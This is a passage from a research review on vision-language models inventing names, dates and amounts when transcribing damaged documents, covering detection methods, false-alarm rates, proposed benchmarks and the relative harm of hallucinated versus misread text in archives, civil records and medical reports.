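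This check needs a second copy, which most pages lack, and the typist may have changed the text. It also misses errors that the model makes in both versions, such as modernising the same old spelling in the manuscript and the typescript.

### Re-reading a word without its context

A program can also crop the image to a single word, have the same model read it again, and flag the word if the answer changes. Cropping greatly reduced rewriting on SceneFaith, and the published rates can be used to estimate roughly how well this check would work. Of the words each model rewrote in the full image, cropping changed the answer for at least 81% with GPT-5.2, 71% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 76% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 83% with Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking. These are minimums because they assume that every word a model rewrote in a crop was one it had also rewritten in the full image.

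False alarms, where cropping changes a word the model had copied correctly, vary more between models. They affected at most 3% of the words Gemini had copied correctly and at most 27% of Qwen's. Both limits are calculated from overall rates, and all the words were legible.

At a blot, the crop removes "Paid to John", the context that suggests a surname. If the model now writes something else or marks the word as unreadable, the program flags the original reading, "Parker". The check fails if the model gives the same default name both times. It will also flag a faded "pounds" that the model read correctly with help from the amount before it. That flag may still be useful to a historian because it marks a reading that depended on context. The program also needs each word's position on the page, which a plain VLM transcription doesn't include but a conventional line finder can help supply.

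### The geometric risk controller

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, combine a length limit with agreement between slightly different views of the same image. Their controller decides whether to release a reading or withhold it for review. At its default setting, it works as follows:

1. It makes five views of a word image: the original and four copies that it has slightly shifted, cropped or resized.
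2. The VLM reads each view with the same prompt and no randomness.
3. The controller evens out spacing and, where appropriate, capitals. It then discards any reading too long for the ink in the image.
4. It withholds the word unless at least three readings remain and one is more common than any other.
5. It calculates q, the share of the remaining readings that match the commonest one, and Δ, their average distance from it. Each distance is the number of edits divided by the length of the longer string.
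6. It releases the commonest reading if q is at least 0.5 and Δ is at most 0.4.

The last test hardly matters at this setting. If three of five readings match, the other two can't raise Δ above 2/5 (0.4). Δ can cause a rejection only when four readings remain, two match, and the other two differ from them and from each other. Gong and colleagues give an example of a majority reading that is rejected because the others are too far from it, but that can't happen with these thresholds.

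The tests of the controller used three VLMs and two standard sets of words cropped from photographs. In the table, a severe failure is an output with at least twice as many errors as the correct word has characters.

| Model | Test set | Released | CER, all words | CER, released | Severe failures, all words | Severe failures, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | IIIT5K | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 3.37% | 0.03% |
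| LLaVA-Phi3 | ICDAR 2013 | 89.0% | 147.4% | 9.3% | 3.56% | 0.37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | IIIT5K | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ICDAR 2013 | 93.0% | 20.1% | 3.7% | 1.64% | 0.18% |
| GLM-OCR | IIIT5K | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 0.37% | 0.07% |
| GLM-OCR | ICDAR 2013 | 96.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

The controller also gave a lower CER than a threshold on token probability that released about as many words. With LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, the CER was 8.4% with the controller and 30.9% with the threshold. With GLM-OCR, which reads text much more accurately, the CERs were 4.0% and 4.4%.

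Most of the large gains come from removing runaway outputs. The controller is much more likely to release ordinary wrong words. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, 76.69% of the released words were exactly right, compared with 13.22% of the withheld ones. Together with the release rate, these figures imply that the controller withheld about 30% of the wrong words and 2% of the correct ones.

An invented surname could easily pass this check. Suppose the five views of the blot produce "Parker" three times, "Porter" once and "Baker" once. Then q is 0.6 and Δ is 0.13, so the controller releases "Parker". Shifting an image by a few pixels tests whether the reading is stable, but it doesn't remove the model's expectation that produced the reading.

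Five views also take 4.5 times as long as one, and using seven gave almost the same results as five. Gong and colleagues suggest reserving the controller for uncertain or important words. They have not tested it on whole pages, where a program would first have to find the words or lines and might lose context that the model needs.

### Blur gates

A blur gate checks the image before transcription, so it can stop a blurred scan before a model invents text for it. Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, trained a small network to sort images into sharp, blurred and uncertain. The network takes the image and a map of its edges, which are weaker in blurred images. If neither "sharp" nor "blurred" reaches a probability of 60%, the gate returns "uncertain", and a larger model or a person can decide.

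On its test images, the gate detected blur with a precision of 0.9981 and a recall of 0.9631, giving an F1 of 0.9803. These scores exclude the uncertain images and come from running the network at five resolutions, which takes about 35 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Running it at a single resolution takes 7 milliseconds and gives an F1 of 0.9746.

All the images came from one set of video frames with motion blur, so the results are weak evidence about documents. The gate also works at about 384 by 384 pixels. Shrinking an A4 page from 3,508 pixels high to 384 would reduce a letter 30 pixels tall to about three, and the gate could no longer detect whether the letter had been legible. A gate for documents would need to process small regions at full resolution. Even then, it would miss sharp handwriting that the model can't read, and it might not classify a sharp-edged blot as blurred.

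A gate that stops blurred images could also reject legible ones. In Singh's test, DeepSeek-OCR read most of the blurred sentences almost perfectly, so rejecting every blurred image would have lost far more good transcriptions than bad ones.

### False alarms when invented words are rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few words are invented. For example, if 100 words in a 10,000-word transcription are invented, a check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 invented words and 495 others. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged words are invented, and the check misses the other 20 invented words.

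In general, if b is the share of words that are invented, r the share of those that the check catches and f the share of other words that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps r at 80% and changes the other two figures.

| Invented words in 10,000 | Other words wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | about 508 | 1.6% |
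| 100 | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 179 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,250 | 64% |

The same problem makes results from hard test sets look better than they would on an ordinary page. LLaVA-Phi3 got 30% of the words on IIIT5K wrong, and 87% of the words the controller withheld were wrong. If the controller withheld the same share of wrong words and the same share of correct words in a text with only 1% wrong, only about 13% of the withheld words would be wrong.

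The check may still be worth using. In the original example, a person who looked up all 575 flagged words would examine under 6% of the text and find 80% of the inventions. Some of the other flagged words would be ordinary misreadings that also need correcting. The person could start with names, dates and amounts.

A second check on the flagged words would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same rates, it would keep 64 of the 80 invented words and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two checks based on agreement are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same faint word can make both fail. A comparison with conventional OCR followed by a re-reading of the crop would probably be closer to independent.

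### A shared test set

These studies use different images, models and measures, so their results don't show which check is best. Gardella and colleagues observe that studies reporting hallucinations often lack a standard method of detecting them. OCR-Quality is the nearest thing to a shared test set, but it contains only one model's output, which one annotator graded page by page on a four-point scale. It doesn't label invented words, so an otherwise correct page with one invented surname could still earn a high grade.

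A suitable test set would combine damaged pages, whose correct text is known from another copy, with undamaged pages to measure false alarms. It should include fixed transcriptions of every page from several VLMs and at least one conventional engine, so that all checks are tested on the same errors. Some checks require rerunning the model on altered images, so at least some of the VLMs should be open models in fixed versions.

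Annotators would link each output word to its place on the page, if it has one, and label it as a correct reading, a misreading, an invention or a correct guess at illegible text. They should record omissions and loops separately. Without the label for correct guesses, a check would get no credit for flagging "Harker" when the model had correctly guessed the name under a blot, even though many historians would want that warning.

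Researchers could then compare the share of invented words that each check finds when it is allowed to flag, say, 1% or 5% of all words. They should also report how many times each check runs a model. About 250 invented words would usually be enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within five percentage points, provided they came from many different pages. If one word in 100 was invented, finding that many on ordinary pages would take 25,000 words, so the set would need extra damaged pages. Researchers would then have to use the formula above to work out how many false alarms to expect in a normal archive.

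## Whether hallucinated text does more harm than misread characters

The harm an error does depends on how often it occurs, how likely it is to go unnoticed and what people do with the wrong text. Hallucinated text may be rarer than misread text, but it could still do more harm because it is harder to notice and often affects details people rely on. A reader would notice a misread name such as "Jolm" but has no reason to check a hallucinated one such as "Parker". Hallucinated text also tends to replace a name, date or amount with another valid one, because context usually shows that a surname belongs in a place but not which surname. People often consult a register or an archive for these details.

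Gardella and colleagues argue that in historical and legal records, a silent correction or completion is potentially worse than a few minor misreadings. They did not measure how such errors affect the people or programs that use the transcriptions, and they call the spread of these errors through later processing an important open problem. They cite evidence that errors in names do disproportionate damage, but it comes largely from conventional OCR. The claim that hallucinated text does more harm therefore rests on an argument, and researchers have measured only some of its steps.

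Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on the reader's access to the page. Someone who compares the transcription with the page will see that a blot covers the surname transcribed as "Parker". A misread digit may be harder to catch this way, because the page has a digit there that looks much like the one transcribed. The argument therefore applies best to people who see only the text, such as database users.

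### An illustrative comparison

Suppose two systems each transcribe 10,000 names, dates and amounts. The figures below are invented to show how the three factors combine. A noticed error counts as one unit of harm, roughly the effort of looking it up and correcting it.

| | Conventional OCR | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 400 | 100 |
| Share of errors that readers miss | 15% | 80% |
| Errors noticed | 340 | 20 |
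| Errors missed | 60 | 80 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 10 units | 940 | 820 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 50 units | 3,340 | 4,020 |

The VLM makes a quarter as many errors but leaves a third more of them in the text after reading. Which system does more harm depends on the cost of a missed error, k. The totals are equal when:

340 + 60k = 20 + 80k, which gives k = 16

The VLM does less harm below 16, and the conventional engine does less harm above it. A newspaper search and a medical record might fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

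These figures favour the argument because they assume readers miss the VLM's errors more than five times as often as the conventional engine's. The counts of real-word errors by Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest a smaller gap. In Ancient Greek, the share of misreadings that were real words was about 1.6 times as high for the VLMs as for the conventional engine Kraken. Even if readers missed the VLM's errors twice as often, say 40 of its 100 errors against 80 of the conventional engine's 400, the VLM would leave fewer errors in the text and do less harm, however serious a missed error was. But being a real word is only a rough guide to whether an error goes unnoticed, and those counts leave out text that a model added where the page had none.

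### Invented middle names in birth certificates

Civil records provide an example of invented text in a document that establishes who someone is. Bottaioli, Tarride and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized vs Diplomatic Annotation*, trained a model to extract names, dates and other details from handwritten birth certificates from Tacuarembó in Uruguay. They used 161 certificates for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing.

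Bottaioli and colleagues trained the model twice on the same images. The first version learned from the registry office's computer records, which often shortened a parent's middle name to an initial, so that "José Enrique Noble" became "José E. Noble". The second learned from exact transcriptions, which took about ten hours to prepare. When a certificate had no middle name, the first version sometimes invented one. The researchers presume it was following the format of its training data. The invented names were probably initials too, since that was the usual format.

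Even an initial can matter in a civil register, where it may be all that separates two people with the same first name and surname. But the study doesn't count the inventions or track what happened to any record. Ignoring capitals and accents, the word error rate for the first parent's name was 36.4% with the office's records and 10.0% with exact transcriptions. Both rates also include wrong initials and ordinary misreadings.

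The study is also indirect evidence about VLMs and illegible text. Its model, DAN, is a smaller network built for reading documents, although it writes its output one token at a time, as a VLM does. Bottaioli and colleagues trace the invented text to the training format, not to illegible handwriting.

Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*, cite these certificates as a warning against models that read and standardise text in a single step. A reader of the output can't tell whether an error came from misreading the marks or from standardising them. In another of their examples, a model expanded the Latin abbreviation "dia" as *diaconus* (deacon) when it stood for *diabolus* (devil). They recommend transcribing the marks first and standardising them in a separate step, so that the first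 transcription remains available for checking. They also advise leaving a personal name abbreviated when the context doesn't identify the person.

Misread digits in the birth certificates were just as hard to notice as an invented initial. Both versions of the model misread the same two of the 20 document numbers, turning 90 into 20 and 1154 into 1156. Nothing about "1156" looks wrong, and a wrong document number could also lead to the wrong person.

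### Clinical reports and prescriptions

On legible medical documents, VLMs can make fewer errors than conventional OCR in the numbers, where errors matter most. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, tested eight systems on printed ultrasound reports from an Indian hospital. Staff had photographed the reports with phones, so many images had blur, shadows or print showing through from the other side. The researchers transcribed 60 of the 340 reports by hand and measured how many of the numbers each system reproduced exactly. The table shows results for six of the systems.

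| System | Type | Mean CER | Numbers reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 VL | VLM | 3.1% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 MM | VLM | 3.5% | 94.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | VLM | 4.0% | 92.7% |
| docTR | Conventional | 10.8% | 88.4% |
| PaddleOCR | Conventional | 11.1% | 67.4% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 18.9% | 75.6% |

All three VLMs are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Qwen-2.5 VL got 5.0% of the numbers wrong and docTR 11.6%. Even if readers noticed none of Qwen's errors, they would have to catch more than 57% of docTR's, or about 80% of Tesseract's, for those systems to leave fewer unnoticed errors. Readers seem unlikely to catch that many misread digits, which usually produce another plausible measurement, although some of the wrong numbers may be missing or visibly garbled.

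This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that VLMs are the more dangerous choice for such reports, but it has an important gap. The measure counts only the numbers in the original report, so a model could add an invented measurement without lowering its score. Qwen's low CER makes long inventions unlikely, but one extra number would barely raise the CER.

VLMs also sometimes transcribed text that the human transcribers had left out, from another document visible in the background of the photograph. That text was in the image, so it isn't hallucinated, but transcribing it could put one patient's details in another's record.

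Handwritten medical notes differ because much more of the text may be illegible. The invented drug dose in *WildHandBench* and the entries that models made in blank prescription fields in *RxScribe Bench* would be dangerous if somebody acted on them. Both benchmarks test transcription, so they show that models can produce dangerous content but not how often a pharmacist or doctor would catch it. KIE-HVQA, which tests models on damaged documents, including prescriptions, also doesn't measure the consequences of what models write.

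### Human rights and legal archives

A false name could do serious damage in the Uruguayan microfilm archive, which investigators use to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs added names when transcribing the archive's lists of people. Depending on the list, an invented entry could make someone appear to have been a prisoner, an informer or an officer. Gardella and colleagues do not report any investigation that relied on such an entry.

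Losing a real name can also do harm in such an archive. A family looking for a relative may search for the name, find nothing and conclude that the archive has no record of that person. Mariño and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 without reasoning reproduced 84.9% of the mentions of people exactly, compared with 53.0% for DocTR, 44.3% for Tesseract and 33.2% for PP-OCRv5. An exact search could therefore find about 32 more of every 100 mentions in Qwen's transcription than in DocTR's.

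Whether that gain outweighs the invented names depends on how many Qwen invented, which Mariño and colleagues did not count, and on how the text is used. Someone using the text to find documents to read can discard a false match after opening the page, but someone compiling a list of victims directly from the text might publish an invented name.

Every system of both types had a higher error rate within important details (names, dates and identifiers) than across the whole text. DocTR's error rate was 16.3% within these details, compared with 10.8% overall, and Qwen's was 11.5%, compared with 9.8%. Part of the difference may come from lists and tables, where a system that reads the columns in the wrong order scores badly even if it reads the names correctly.

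Speed also affects what people can find, because a search can't find a name on a page that nobody has transcribed. Qwen took 53.9 seconds a page in these tests and DocTR 0.57 seconds. At those speeds, one computer would need about five years to transcribe the archive's 3 million pages with Qwen and about 20 days with DocTR.

### Effects on search and name recognition

Researchers have measured in some detail how misread characters affect search. Names matter most because, according to Hamdi and colleagues' *In Depth Analysis of the Impact of OCR Errors* (2022), most queries to digital libraries contain one. In *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues separated the effect of errors in names from the effect of errors in other words.

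They took 400 queries and 40,724 short documents and replaced characters in the documents with others that OCR systems commonly confuse. In some versions they altered only names and in others only the remaining words, changing between one and five characters in each affected word. They then ran three kinds of search:

- **Exact search** matches the words of the query as they are spelled.
- **Fuzzy search** also accepts words that differ by a few letters.
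- **Dense search** uses a neural network to compare the meaning of the query with that of each document.

The table gives the scores when every name, or every other word, had errors. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the first ten results rank the relevant documents.

| Search | No errors | One error in every name | Five errors in every name | One error in every other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
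| Exact | 0.389 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.297 |
| Fuzzy | 0.401 | 0.341 | 0.148 | 0.295 |
| Dense | 0.558 | 0.307 | 0.202 | 0.379 |

One wrong character in every name cut the quality of exact search by 63%, although only 16% of the words were wrong. The same error in every other word cut it by about 25%. So a misread letter in a name can seriously harm search, even if a human reader would recognise the name at once.

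But the 63% figure comes from an extreme case. When 40% of the names had an error, exact search lost only about 9%, presumably because the documents still contained other matching words. Small differences in these scores mean little, since runs on supposedly unaltered documents differed by up to 0.025.

Jaud and colleagues found that fuzzy search recovered most of the loss from single wrong characters but almost none of the loss from five. This is some indirect evidence that replacing a whole name is worse than misreading a letter. A fuzzy search for "Harker" would probably find "Harkcr" and "Parker", which each differ by one letter, but it would not find "Thompson". However, the study tested only altered characters, not names replaced with other valid names, so it did not measure how often people would retrieve a record about the wrong person.

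A similar gap affects studies of named entity recognition, in which a program finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, place or organisation. LUKE, one of the four recognisers that Jaud and colleagues tested, scored an F1 of 0.943 on clean text, 0.805 with one wrong character in every name, and 0.560 with five. When the errors were in all the words outside the names instead, the score fell only to 0.912 with one wrong character per word and 0.892 with five.

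An invented "Parker" would probably cause no such fall, because the recogniser would correctly label it as a person's name. The wrong name would then enter the database with no sign of a problem. Misread characters therefore do more harm by this measure, but the measure doesn't test whether the name matches the one on the page.

Question-answering systems can pass on either kind of error. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. In an example from *MultiOCR-QA* (2025), the question was who read out a report in a Swiss assembly, and the answer was "Bürgermeistet Mousson", with the last letter of the German word for mayor misread. A reader can easily spot the slip and still identify the man. If the transcription had contained a different surname, the answer would have been just as fluent but would have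 named the wrong person.

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of RAG on 11 types of industrial document, found that structural and semantic errors can cause substantial retrieval failures even when character and word error rates are low. This supports the complaint that error rates miss important damage. But it does not show that hallucinated text caused the failures, because structural errors, such as a table read in the wrong order, are not hallucinations.

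### Silent errors without a language model

A well-known case of silently altered numbers involved neither a language model nor OCR. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned construction documents showing three rooms of different sizes, and the scan gave all three the same size. Infopackets' *Flaw Results In Xerox Scanners Making Costly Errors* reports that the wrong numbers were in the scanned image itself. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* documents how the case developed.

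The cause was JBIG2, an image compression method. Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* explains that the machine stored image patches in a dictionary and reused them in place of patches it treated as similar, so one digit could replace another. Xerox accepted that this could happen with small or hard-to-read print, but called it unlikely in normal documents at the factory settings. The fault affected scans saved as files, but not ordinary copies or faxes.

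The replacement digits were as sharp as the rest of the page, and comparing a transcription with the paper original could have exposed them, but comparing it with the scan would not. Kriesel and others raised possible consequences such as a building error or a wrong drug dose, and people now raise the same concerns about VLMs. Confusing similar shapes can evidently produce errors that are valid and hard to notice, at least in numbers.

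Conventional systems can also make misread names look valid when a program corrects them afterwards. *Large Scale Genealogical Information Extraction From Handwritten Quebec Parish Records* (2023) describes a project that compared each transcribed name with a list of more than 1.8 million known names and chose the best match, allowing for handwritten letters that look alike. This corrects many errors, but when the best match is wrong, it replaces an obvious misreading with a real name, which makes the error hard to notice. An invented name would also pass this check if it was on the list.

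Even with selective checking, such errors can be common. *REE-HDSC* (2024), a project on death certificates from Curaçao, used Transkribus and a rule for deciding which names to accept. The rule accepted 63% of the names, of which about 85% were correct, and left the rest for people to process. Out of 1,000 names, it would accept 630, and about 95 of those would be wrong. These results came from parts of scans already known to contain the names, so automatic page analysis would add further errors.

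The harm an error does therefore depends partly on whether readers can notice it, and only partly on whether it is a misreading or hallucinated text. In names and ordinary words, a larger share of errors is probably hard to notice with VLMs than with conventional OCR. The difference is much smaller for numbers, because most misread digits already produce another valid number.

### A test with planted errors

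Researchers could test this directly by planting both kinds of error in transcriptions and asking people to review them. The errors should come from the real output of conventional engines and VLMs, and both kinds should occur equally often in names, dates and amounts. Otherwise the test might compare a misspelled "the" with an invented surname and show only that errors in surnames matter more.

The misreadings should include some that happen to be valid, such as "Parker" for a legible "Harker", and the researchers should score these separately from invalid ones like "Jolm". If reviewers missed the valid misreadings as often as the inventions, the danger would come from how plausible the wrong text was, regardless of its cause.

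Half the reviewers should see only the text, and half should also have the page image, because invented text may be hard to notice on its own but easy to spot when the image shows a blot in its place. The errors also need to be fairly rare, since people who expect one in every line will probably check more carefully than an archivist would. With about 400 chances to catch each kind of error, the study could measure the difference in detection rates to within roughly seven percentage points, if those chances were spread over enough reviewers and pages that no single reviewer or page dominated the result.

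Measuring the harm from the remaining errors would take more than a detection test, so the reviewers, or a second group, should also use the corrected text for a realistic task, such as finding every payment to one person or copying the doses from a set of prescriptions. The researchers would then count the wrong results and rate how serious each one was.

Researchers should then repeat the task with complete, unaltered transcriptions from a conventional engine and a VLM, so that each kind of error occurs at its natural rate. Even if an invented name does more harm than a misread one, the VLM might still lead to fewer wrong results overall because it makes fewer errors. In that case, an archive would have good reason to choose the VLM and focus its checking on names.
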